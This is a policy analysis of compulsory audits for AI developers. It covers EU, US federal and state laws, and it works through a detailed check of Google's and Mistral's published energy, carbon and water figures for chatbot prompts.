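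### What the Digital Services Act's audits have produced

The Digital Services Act is the closest thing to a trial of compulsory audits for large technology companies. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for their own yearly audits. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell that company certain other services in the year before or after the audit.

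The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the auditing. For each legal duty, the auditor had to say whether the platform complied, complied with some reservations, or didn't comply. Auditors reported many passes but also failures at several platforms, and the platforms published their responses. Outsiders can therefore see which duties a company failed to meet and check the next year whether it has fixed the failures. The Illinois law could produce an equally detailed report but doesn't require one.

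The audits have been less useful on the hardest questions. Auditors can fairly easily check whether a platform has a complaints form or a database of advertisements. But the law also requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, such as harm to children or elections. An auditor can confirm that a platform assessed these risks and took some measures, but has no agreed standard for deciding whether the measures were enough. Auditors of frontier AI will face the same difficulty.

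The audits also haven't replaced investigation by a regulator. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came from a case it had opened in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit. The audits' effect on platform safety is hard to isolate because the duties, the audits and the threat of fines all arrived at about the same time.

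### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have *preempted*, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

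Obernolte and Trahan then made part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

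Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others.

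None of these is law. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would make audits compulsory. This weakens the argument that audits are unworkable, because OpenAI would be among the first companies audited. But a developer could support audits in general and still oppose a strict auditor, unredacted reports for regulators or an auditor that the state assigns, so legislators should ask OpenAI about those details.

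### Audits as a legal shield

Passing an audit might protect a developer from being sued. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down, and the hospital sues the developer, which had recently passed an audit. The law could treat that audit in several ways.

SB 813 initially offered developers very strong legal protection. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill as it stood that March, described it as giving civil immunity for harm from a model that a state-designated private body had certified. With full immunity, a hospital suing over such harm would lose even if it could show that the developer had been careless.

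The legislature's summaries show that one early version of the bill contained a *rebuttable presumption* that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The court would assume this unless the hospital proved otherwise, which would be hard because most of the evidence would be inside the company.

Lawmakers dropped this protection. Under the final law, an audit conducted to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can cite its audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor examined an older version or didn't test agents. The court then decides how much weight to give the audit.

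This is the right rule, because a conclusion about one version and a few risks shouldn't decide a case about something else. It also reduces the value of a lenient auditor, since a weak audit may be discredited by questioning in court. The wording is a little odd, though, because it makes the fact of an audit relevant without mentioning the result. A developer could cite an audit that went badly, although the hospital would presumably then ask to see the report.

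Illinois gives developers no such protection. Its law leaves all their duties under other laws in place, so a developer that passes the audit can still be negligent.

Audits can also hurt developers in court. Cooley warns clients that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policies and practice, and that the findings may be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of *legal privilege*, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. That is normal legal advice, but a company could use privilege to withhold embarrassing material from the auditor. An audit law should specify that privilege doesn't excuse a developer from providing ordinary test results and decision records.

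### Box-ticking, cost and weak standards

Another common worry is that compulsory audits will only produce paperwork. Under New York City's hiring law, employers could comply by publishing a number, however bad it was. A developer in Illinois might similarly produce a well-organized framework, minutes of the right meetings and a signed report without changing how it builds its models.

The Illinois law has some protection against this, because the auditor must assess internal controls and whether senior staff have real authority. Cooley reads the law as requiring companies to demonstrate that their processes work as intended. How well the law works will depend on how auditors apply it. It would be harder to satisfy with paperwork if it required auditors to repeat a sample of the developer's safety tests and interview the staff who ran them.

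Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois law covers. Staff time spent answering the auditor's questions might cost more than the fee, but developers of frontier models can afford that too.

Small audit firms have more reason to complain. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the responsible agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The final law may be cheaper to run, and the state could cover some of the cost. But high fees would keep out the small specialist groups that know most about frontier models. Illinois avoids this problem by charging the large developers the cost of running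 its law.

The most serious of these objections is that auditors don't yet have good standards to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, says that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Companies' own frameworks can't supply the missing standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that these frameworks had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions.

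This is a good reason to keep expectations for the first audits modest, but it doesn't justify waiting. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, secured its model weights or approved a release before the results came in, even without a settled science of AI risk. Doing real audits will also help auditors develop better methods. Illinois has given them until 2028, and SB 813 requires California to set up working groups on standards, whose members include engineers from competing companies and safety experts.

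In the meantime, a law should require auditors to report separate conclusions on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, even though auditors would sometimes disagree about the second question.

### Conflicting state rules

Developers also fear having to satisfy different rules in every state. So far this hasn't happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and says together they amount to a national standard in practice. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only Illinois requires an audit, so developers don't yet face conflicting audit requirements.

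California and Illinois have also tried to prevent duplication. SB 813 requires the state to accept, where practicable, audits completed for similar requirements elsewhere. Illinois will let developers comply by following a federal law instead, if that law has equivalent rules on incidents and independent audits. Illinois does not allow the same for other states' laws, which would be a sensible addition.

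The Assure Act could end this consistency. Its thresholds differ from those in Illinois, and a large developer might be assigned an evaluator by California and choose its own auditor for Illinois. That would be inconvenient, but both would use much of the same evidence, and Illinois could agree to accept the California evaluator's work.

A single federal law would be simpler for everyone if it were at least as strict as the state laws. But Congress might override the state laws before writing audit rules, leaving developers with no compulsory audits in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by adopting Illinois's condition that a federal law replaces the state's rules only if it requires an equivalent audit.

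## The case for and against auditing AI's environmental impact

Illinois will require an audit of catastrophic risks, so the auditor will have no duty to look at a developer's energy, water or carbon figures. Several groups want outsiders to check those figures too, though most say more about what companies should publish than about who should check it.

### Who wants outside checks

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) make the most direct request, asking developers to measure and publish the environmental impact of each stage of a model's life, companies that use AI to include that impact in their sustainability accounts, and governments to make reporting compulsory. They also want standard methods of verification and assurance, partly to prevent *greenwashing* (presenting an organization's environmental record as better than it is). No single standard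 for assessing AI's sustainability exists yet. ISO, the OECD and the nonprofit Green Software Foundation are working on the problem, but formal standards may take years.

Luccioni and colleagues also propose requiring companies to count the carbon from the grid that each data center uses (*location-based* emissions). Current rules also let companies report *market-based* figures, which they can lower by buying clean power or certificates for it.

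Their proposal doesn't specify who should choose and pay the auditor, or whether the audit should provide limited or reasonable assurance. Two of them also created the AI Energy Score, an efficiency rating that the paper recommends to companies buying AI, so they have some stake in the kind of measurement they propose.

*Engineering Responsible AI* (2025), advice to governments from the National Engineering Policy Centre, a British alliance of engineering bodies, concentrates on reporting. It recommends requiring data centers to report their energy and water use, carbon emissions and recycling of electronic waste. It mentions audits only briefly, as a legal requirement that would encourage companies to adopt tools for measuring AI's risks. It also recommends that clean-energy certificates come with auditable data on when and where the energy was generated.

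More than 100 civil society groups signed *Within Bounds*, the Green Screen Coalition's joint statement for the February 2025 AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments in Paris. They want operators to publish each data center's water and electricity use, including the share of electricity from fossil fuels, and to disclose a project's impacts before building it. They also want governments to cap data centers' energy demand or impose a moratorium. They don't ask for independent audits. A town could use an audit to check a data center's water figure, but the signatories mainly want the town to have a say in whether the data center is built.

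### How little developers disclose

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. They counted a *direct disclosure* if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and an *indirect disclosure* if it released enough for outsiders to estimate them, such as the amount of computing used in training or the model's weights. They found no direct disclosures before 2019, and the share of models with one peaked at 10% in 2022. Developers disclosed less after the launch of ChatGPT, and by the first quarter of 2025 most new models had neither kind of disclosure.

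The paper also covers usage in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Of its 20 most-used models, one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had a direct disclosure and three had an indirect one. By amount of text processed, 84% of use went to models with no disclosure, 14% to models with an indirect one and 2% to the Llama model.

OpenRouter mostly serves people who build software, so the 84% figure doesn't represent AI use in general. The count also came before Google published its estimate for a single chatbot query later in 2025. A "direct disclosure" may be only a rough calculation based on the hardware's power rating and a country's average electricity mix.

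These numbers measure how often developers publish something, not how often the published figures are wrong. Supporters of audits also face the problem that an auditor normally checks a claim, and most developers haven't made one. The auditor could instead measure the impact, which accountants already recognize as a direct engagement, but the developer would have to give the auditor access.

When companies don't publish their energy use, other people guess at it. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, and 53 of them repeated that a query takes about 3 watt-hours, or ten times as much as a Google search. That figure combines a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no role at OpenAI, with Google's 2009 estimate of the energy used by a search.

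Another popular claim, that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes, comes from a 2019 estimate of 284 metric tons for an unusually expensive automated search for a better model design. That figure is far too high for most models, but Meta reported emissions 40 times as high for its Llama 3 family.

So secrecy can hurt developers as well as the public, which is a good argument for publishing environmental figures. It is a weaker argument for auditing them, since even an unaudited figure from OpenAI would probably be better than one based on a 2009 blog post.

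### Comparing companies' statements with other evidence

The case for audits also needs evidence that companies' published claims mislead people. *AI Greenwashing?* (Potasznik, 2026) checked what Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Meta said about minerals, energy, water and pollution against journalism, academic research and the companies' own small print. It tested whether a company had reassured the public and then quietly backed away, a pattern Potasznik calls "press release ethics".

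Of the 20 verdicts, covering five companies on four subjects, 17 were guilty. In the other three cases, Microsoft's statements on water showed "tendencies" toward the pattern, its statements on energy were neutral, and OpenAI had published no position on minerals to judge.

The most convincing findings come from comparing one company document with another. Amazon advertised a Kindle whose battery used 100% recycled cobalt, but recycled material made up only 18% of the device, according to its fact sheet. Google said that magnets in one of its watches used 100% recycled rare earths, and explained in a footnote on page 117 that most of the magnets' weight was other material. Both 100% claims may be literally true, so an auditor who checked only those claims would pass them. An environmental audit would therefore need criteria that also cover what a company leaves out.

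Other verdicts are less well supported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the water use of a typical ChatGPT query at 0.000085 gallons, or about a fifteenth of a teaspoon. Potasznik calls this "comically undercalculated" and cites journalists who multiplied it by 800 million users making one query a day, which gives 68,000 gallons a day. But that calculation uses Altman's figure, so it can't show that the figure is too low.

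The total, about 25 million gallons a year, isn't obviously alarming either. It is 0.3% of the 8.1 billion gallons Google reported for its data centers and offices in 2024. To refute Altman, someone would need OpenAI's records and a list of what the figure counts, which may or may not include water used by power stations.

Potasznik also treats rising emissions as evidence of bad faith. Google's were 48% above their 2019 level in 2023, and Microsoft's rose 29% between 2020 and 2023, although both companies had promised cuts. But both published these increases themselves, and missing a target is greenwashing only if the company hides the failure or pretends to be on course. The paper also cites one source in which Amazon's emissions have tripled since 2019 and another in which they have risen by 33%, and doesn't explain the difference.

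One person made all 20 judgments, without a scoring rule that a second reader could apply, so the study does not establish that 85% of AI companies' environmental statements are greenwashing. It does show that some claims deserve a closer look. It also quotes Meta's warning that, unless otherwise noted, its sustainability report had "not been externally assured or verified by an independent third party". Meta's figures may be accurate, but readers mostly have to take the company's word for them.

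### Claims that AI helps the climate

Companies also claim that AI will cut emissions elsewhere by more than it adds. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, collected 154 claims of climate benefits from eight sources. The best evidence cited was a published academic paper for 26% of the claims, a corporate publication for 29%, and news media, nonprofits, institutions or unpublished papers for 8%. The remaining 36%, about 55 claims, cited no evidence.

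Joshi also sorted the claims by type of technology. All but four concerned what the report calls "traditional" AI, such as software that forecasts wind or finds rooftops in satellite images. The other four concerned consumer chatbots and similar tools, which Joshi expects to cause most of the growth in energy use. If that is right, a company can't use the benefits of wind forecasting to excuse a chatbot's emissions, because it could build the forecasting software without the chatbot.

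The sample was small and uneven. Four of the eight sources came from Microsoft, and two were chapters of the same International Energy Agency report. The "traditional" group included chatbots trained on a narrow set of documents, which makes the two groups look more distinct than they are. A missing citation doesn't make a claim false, and a cited claim may misreport its source. Joshi published the full list, so critics can sort it again.

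The study also left out the mathematical models that some of the sources use to predict a net global benefit, so its conclusion that such a benefit has no credible basis goes too far. Joshi is an advocate as well as an analyst. Beyond Fossil Fuels, a campaign group that helped write the civil society statement, published the report on its website.

Some individual claims still rest on weak evidence. Google has repeated a claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced it to the consulting firm BCG, as did Luccioni and colleagues. BCG had based the figure on its experience with clients.

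Google also reported that a mapping tool for solar installers would help its partners avoid 6 million tons of emissions, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. According to the footnotes, the 6 million tons were the savings from all the solar panels, including any that people would have installed anyway.

An auditor could check the tool's own emissions, about 1,000 tons, against computing records. The 6 million tons of savings are harder to check, because they depend on what homeowners would have done without the tool. Google may still be right that the tool saves more than it emits, since it would break even if it caused only one in every 6,000 of those tons to be saved. But the auditor should report separate conclusions on emissions and savings, so that readers don't trust a guess about the savings because the emissions were measured well.

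### The case against a wider audit

Brundage and colleagues limit safety audits to harms directly linked to a company's conduct. This excludes *structural risks*, which arise as AI changes the systems around it. Their examples include economy-wide changes and a society so reliant on AI that power cuts do more damage. They don't mention carbon or water in that passage. They also say they aren't opposed to auditing structural risks, and that company-level transparency rules could be useful. Opponents of environmental audits can therefore cite them only for the narrower point that a safety audit needs limits.

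Some environmental harm would pass their test. A company that drains the local groundwater harms identifiable neighbors, even though nobody could link a particular flood to one developer's emissions. Potasznik cites a New York Times report that Amazon, while building a data center in Indiana, asked to pump 2.2 million gallons of water an hour for 730 days. State officials were investigating whether the pumping had dried up nearby wells. A company is also directly responsible for a false energy figure it reports, whatever its electricity use did to the climate.

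Another objection is that safety and environmental audits need different skills. A safety auditor has to draw out any dangerous abilities a model has, while an environmental auditor reads meters and utility bills and knows the rules of carbon accounting. Few of the several hundred people who assess frontier AI safety could do the environmental work. But the engineers and accountants who check carbon figures come from a different profession, so hiring them needn't take anyone away from safety. The main overlap is that both kinds of auditor need records of how a company used its chips.

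The more serious worry is that a wider scope would weaken the safety work. If a developer agrees to spend $1 million on one audit and the environmental part costs $200,000, the safety part loses a fifth of its budget. The developer's staff also have limited time for an auditor's questions, and a flattering carbon figure could distract readers from a bad safety finding. Brundage and colleagues expect auditing to always have some costs, and want companies and governments to allocate it efficiently. The worry is plausible, but it depends on a fixed budget, and a law could require separate money for each part.

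Environmental auditors would also lack agreed criteria. Corrêa and Mönig's *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) calls for developers of high-risk systems to offset their emissions, for example by paying for reforestation, but the Green Screen Coalition and its cosigners reject carbon offsets as a false solution.

The choice between market-based and location-based carbon accounting causes a similar problem. The National Engineering Policy Centre cites a 2024 Guardian investigation that found emissions from the data centers of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple could be up to 662% higher than the official figures. A gap like that can come from the accounting method alone, so an auditor who applied the companies' own method might have found nothing wrong.

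Accounting firms already offer assurance on corporate sustainability reports. Opponents can fairly ask why AI needs a separate environmental audit if other industries manage with this assurance.

### Three possible designs

| | One combined audit | Separate environmental audit | Existing corporate reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A lead auditor with safety and environmental specialists | Environmental auditors the developer doesn't choose | The company's usual sustainability auditor, if it has one |
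| What it covers | Safety and environment in one report | Energy, water and carbon from AI | Usually the whole company |
| Main advantage | The company hands over its records once | Its own budget and staff | Cheap and already running |
| Main weakness | Could take time from safety work | A second team needs access to secrets | AI's share can disappear into the total |

A combined audit would suit a buyer who wants one document. Corrêa and Mönig of the University of Bonn offer a possible blueprint for certification that covers sustainability as well as safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and truthfulness.

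Their carbon limits show how this could go wrong. They class a system as an "unacceptable" risk if it emits more than 50 tons in a month of training or use, and the only requirement they suggest for such a system is to shut it down. Meta reported 8,930 tons for training Llama 3.1 405B, so it would have had to spread the training over nearly 15 years to stay within the limit. Frontier developers would fail an audit on their carbon emissions before anyone had assessed their safety.

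The limits also conflict with one another. A system that emits just under 50 grams per use can count as minimal risk, but it would become unacceptable if it were used slightly more than a million times in a month. A combined audit doesn't have to adopt these limits, but it would need a separate conclusion for each subject so that a failure on one didn't hide the result on another.

A *separate environmental audit* could borrow the independence rules proposed for safety audits. A public body would assign the auditor and set the fee, and a second team would check a sample of the work. The best evidence for these rules is the Gujarat factory experiment, which tested them in environmental audits. Second checks should be easier than in safety audits because the second team can reread an electricity meter. The drawback is that another group of outsiders would have access to computing records that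 could reveal the size of a secret training run. The safety auditor could reduce this risk by confirming the computing totals and giving the environmental auditor only those.

*Existing corporate reporting* needs no new institution, but it often covers a company's total environmental impact rather than AI's share of it. If a company's electricity use rises by 25% and an auditor confirms the total, readers still can't tell whether AI caused a tenth of the increase or nearly all of it. Joshi reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta have each named AI as a cause of their growing energy use, without disclosing how much of the growth came from AI computing. OpenAI had not published an environmental report when Potasznik wrote, so there was none to audit.

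A separate audit looks best for the largest developers, provided the auditor can reuse figures already checked for the corporate report. A line in the ordinary report is probably enough for a smaller company that rents its computing.

### What each side would need to show

Supporters of audits have good evidence that developers publish little, and some evidence that what they publish can mislead. They still need to show that the figures are often wrong by enough to change a decision, such as which model a company buys or whether a town approves a data center. A developer could help by letting two teams measure the energy used to train one model, without seeing each other's work. If the teams' results were far apart, the methods wouldn't be ready for audits. If the results were close and the developer had reported only half the energy the teams measured, the case for audits would be much stronger.

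Supporters also need to show that audits would achieve something compulsory publication wouldn't. If every data center had to publish its monthly electricity and water use, utilities and local journalists might catch many errors at little cost. Audits would be more useful for figures that outsiders can't check against another source, such as the share of a data center's electricity that went to one model.

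Opponents who say existing assurance is enough could test that claim by trying to use a large developer's audited sustainability report to work out how much electricity its AI used. If they can't, existing assurance is not enough to establish that figure.

People who worry that environmental checks would weaken safety audits could test this by giving several audit teams the same budget and records containing the same planted safety faults. Half of the teams would also have to check the energy figures. If those teams found clearly fewer of the faults, that would be a strong reason to keep the two audits separate, but not a reason to oppose an environmental audit with its own staff and funding.

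## Checking an environmental claim step by step

In August 2025, Google published figures for the energy, carbon and water footprint of its Gemini chatbot. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 milliliters of water. The authors all worked at Google, and they don't mention any outside check. But they explain their method in enough detail to show how an auditor could test the claim.

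Few newer figures are available. In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh without explaining what that included. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, no major provider published its energy use per token (a word or piece of a word). Google and the French developer Mistral had published figures per prompt or per response, both in 2025.

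### Fixing the claim and its unit

Google's figures cover text prompts in Gemini Apps, its chatbot product. They don't cover image or video generation, or software that other companies build on Gemini. Google also doesn't state how long the median prompt or its answer was, so outsiders can't convert the figures into energy per token without guessing.

Google's "median" of 0.24 Wh is one model's average energy use per prompt. Google calculated this average for each of its models, ranked the models by it, and found which model had handled the middle prompt. The figure therefore mixes that model's long answers with its short ones, whereas a median would normally be found by ranking all the prompts by their own energy use and picking the middle one.

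An auditor should start by writing down the exact quantity, product, period and statistic, and get the company to agree to them, because even specialists can get a claim like this wrong. Elsworth and colleagues reported that over a year, energy per median prompt fell 33-fold and emissions from that electricity fell 47-fold. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026) cites the 47-fold fall as a fall in electricity use.

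The auditor should also ask whether the unit still describes how people use AI. Llopis-Garcia estimates from Anthropic's published average costs that a software developer working with a coding agent may trigger about 276 model requests a day. At the same paper's estimate of 1.15 Wh per request for a mid-size model, those requests would use about 320 Wh, as much as about 1,300 median Gemini prompts.

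### Drawing the system boundary

The system boundary is the list of what a figure includes and leaves out. Google's looks like this:

| Item | In Google's figures? |
|---|---|
| AI chips in use | Yes, 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory that support them | Yes, 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | Yes, 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | Yes, 0.02 Wh |
| Manufacture of the chips and supporting machines | In the carbon figure only |
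| Training the model | No |
| Outside networks and users' devices | No |
| Water used by power stations | No |

This boundary is wider than the one used in many earlier studies, which measured only the AI chips. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centers, they got 0.10 Wh. So two honest measurements of the same product's energy use can differ by a factor of 2.4.

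Leaving out *training* matters more for carbon. Google doesn't disclose Gemini's training emissions, but Bistline and colleagues assume 10,000 tons for a leading model, spread over the 100 trillion tokens it serves in its lifetime. They also guess that Google's median prompt involved about 500 tokens. Training would then add 0.05 g per prompt, more than the whole published figure. This would fall to 0.005 g if the model served ten times as many tokens, and rise to 0.5 g if it served a tenth as many.

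No leading developer publishes the number of tokens a model handles over its lifetime, and people disagree about what counts as training. Llopis-Garcia cites Epoch AI estimates that the final training run made up only 10% to 23% of research and development computing at three developers, with the rest going to experiments, failed runs and other work. An auditor should therefore keep training out of the per-prompt figure and ask the company to publish it as a separate total. Bistline and colleagues also recommend a separate line for training.

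The *water* figure covers only cooling at the data centers, but many power stations consume water too. Llopis-Garcia's world averages imply that generating electricity consumes about 3.1 liters per kilowatt-hour (kWh). At that rate, power stations would add about 0.75 mL to the water used for a 0.24 Wh prompt, bringing the total to about 1 mL, four times the published figure. Much of the added water is attributed to hydropower, and without that share the total would be about 0.64 mL.

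Companies can also report either the water they take from a source (*withdrawal*) or the part they don't return (*consumption*). Google reports consumption, which averages 80% of its withdrawals. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that consumption is the better guide to local scarcity. They also point out that water problems are local. Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used about 1.3 billion gallons of drinking water in 2024. The figure of five drops per prompt is an average across Google's data centers, so a Council Bluffs resident would learn nothing from it about the local supply.

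### Tracing the figures to meters

Google measures the electricity that each machine draws at its power supply. Its software tags every computing job, so Google can tell which machines ran which model, for how long, and how much of that time they sat idle. Google adds up the energy, including what the smaller models use to sort prompts and rank answers. It then multiplies the total by a ratio for cooling and other overhead, and divides by the number of prompts.

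That ratio is *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a data center's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. Google's average is 1.09, so every 100 kWh of computing needs another 9 kWh for everything else.

An auditor could pick machines and hours at random, attach separate meters to some of the machines, and compare the readings with Google's records. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, the auditor would accept the 0.24 Wh figure if the recalculated value fell between 0.228 and 0.252 Wh.

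Accurate readings can still be incomplete. The energy Google has assigned to all its jobs at a site, plus overhead, should match the total on the electricity bill. If the bill shows 100 million kWh and the records account for only 92 million, Gemini may have used some or all of the other 8 million. The auditor would need records for the whole site to find this gap, because the Gemini records alone could show no errors.

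The prompt count matters as much as the energy. If automatic retries wrongly inflated the count by 10%, the true figure would be 0.264 Wh per prompt. The auditor should also check which product the idle machines belong to. A company could lower its chatbot's figure by assigning spare machines to a product whose energy use it doesn't publish.

### Recomputing the result

A reader can check much of the arithmetic using only the published paper. The four energy items add up to 0.24 Wh. After Google subtracted its clean-power purchases, its electricity had an emission factor of 94 g per kWh, so 0.24 Wh emits 0.023 g. Hardware manufacturing and Google's direct emissions add 0.010 g. The total is 0.033 g, which Google rounds to 0.03 g.

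For water, Google multiplies the energy without overhead, about 0.22 Wh, by 1.15 liters per kWh. That gives 0.253 mL. Rounding in the 0.22 can explain the difference from the published figure of 0.26 mL.

The check turns up one mistake. For the narrower measurement of 0.10 Wh, the paper's text gives 0.01 g of carbon and 0.15 mL of water, but its table gives 0.02 g and 0.12 mL. Multiplying 0.10 Wh by 1.15 mL per Wh gives 0.115 mL, so the table's water figure is probably correct. The mistake doesn't affect the headline figures, but an auditor should ask Google to correct it.

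### Median or mean

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest and can distort an average. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but it is a poor guide to Gemini's total energy use.

Suppose one model answers 90% of prompts at 0.24 Wh each and another answers 10% at 5 Wh each. The median is 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.72 Wh, which is about three times the median. A billion prompts would use about 720,000 kWh, but multiplying the median by a billion would give only 240,000 kWh. If the second model's energy use per prompt doubled, the mean would rise to about 1.22 Wh and the median wouldn't change.

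The median can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 Wh per prompt, a large one uses 5 Wh, and the small model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%. The median falls from 5 Wh to 0.2 Wh, a 25-fold improvement, while the mean falls by less than 4%. Google credits most of its 33-fold improvement to better models, and nothing in its paper shows that a shift like this explains the improvement. But an auditor should calculate the mean for both years before accepting a claim about progress. Google already has the total energy and the number of prompts, so this would take very little work.

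### Market-based or location-based carbon

Google's carbon figure is market-based, so it includes a credit for the clean electricity the company buys. A location-based figure would use only the average emissions of the grids that supply its data centers, which were 345 g per kWh in 2024. Google subtracted 251 g for its clean-power purchases and used the remaining 94 g in its calculation.

Without that credit, generating 0.24 Wh emits 0.083 g, or about 0.093 g including hardware and direct emissions. On a somewhat dirtier grid, assumed to emit 400 g per kWh, generating the electricity alone would emit about 0.096 g, three times the published figure. The gap between location-based and market-based figures can be much wider. Meta reported 11,390 tons of location-based emissions for training Llama 3.3 and zero market-based emissions.

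Market-based accounting gives companies a reason to pay for clean power, and some of that money helps build wind and solar farms. But a company can buy solar power generated on summer afternoons and count it against electricity its servers used on winter nights, when gas plants may have been running. Location-based figures are closer to what the grid emitted, but they give a company no credit for a contract that got a wind farm built.

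An auditor can check that the contracts exist and that nobody else has claimed the same certificates. Bistline and colleagues warn that a provider could assign all its clean power to one product, which would cut that product's reported emissions to almost nothing without the provider buying any more. Google avoided this by using its company-wide average. That average may still be wrong for Gemini if Gemini runs mostly where the grid is unusually clean or dirty.

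The effects of these choices multiply. With the invented mix of prompts above and a grid at 400 g per kWh, electricity for the mean prompt would emit about 0.29 g, nearly ten times the published 0.03 g, even though every meter reading was correct. Google should publish the mean alongside the median, and the location-based figure alongside the market-based one.

### Wording the conclusion

If the readings, prompt counts and contracts all passed these tests, an auditor could write:

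> In our opinion, 0.24 Wh is the correct average, within 5%, for the model that handled the median Gemini Apps text prompt in May 2025. It covers electricity used in Google's data centers to answer prompts, but not training, outside networks or users' devices. Emissions were about 0.03 g after crediting Google's clean-power purchases and 0.09 g without that credit. Cooling consumed about 0.26 mL of water. Power stations consumed more water, which we did not measure. Google estimated the emissions from making the hardware. We reviewed its method, and nothing came to our attention to suggest that the estimate was materially wrong. Multiplying these figures by the number of prompts will not give Gemini's total impact.

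The auditor gives reasonable assurance on the electricity, which meters can confirm, and only limited assurance on the hardware.

The conclusion would go out of date quickly. Google's energy use per median prompt changed 33-fold in the year before May 2025, so even a perfect audit of that month would be a poor guide to how much energy prompts use in December 2026.

### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

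Mistral AI published its figures a month before Google and used a different method. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarizes a life-cycle assessment, which counts a product's impacts from raw materials onward. A 400-token answer from Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, emitted 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent and consumed 45 mL of water, which is 38 times Google's carbon figure and about 170 times its water figure.

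The published figures don't show that Gemini is 38 times cleaner, because Mistral used location-based accounting and Google didn't. Putting Google's figure on the same basis reduces the gap to about 12 times. Mistral may also have generated longer answers, or used a larger model, less efficient servers or a higher estimate for hardware. The published figures aren't detailed enough to separate these causes.

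Llopis-Garcia reports that Mistral calculated its figure of 1.14 g per answer for the French grid, which emits about 53 g per kWh. If all 1.14 g came from electricity, one answer would have used about 21 Wh, nearly 90 times Google's median. Part of the 1.14 g must come from making the servers, and an auditor should ask how much.

Mistral's total is also unclear. The company gives 20,400 tons as the footprint of training Mistral Large 2, but describes the same number as the model's impact by January 2025, after 18 months of use. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* took it to include both training and use. But Mistral released the model in July 2024, so it can't have been in public use for 18 months by January 2025. Mistral should say what the number covers before anyone tries to verify it.

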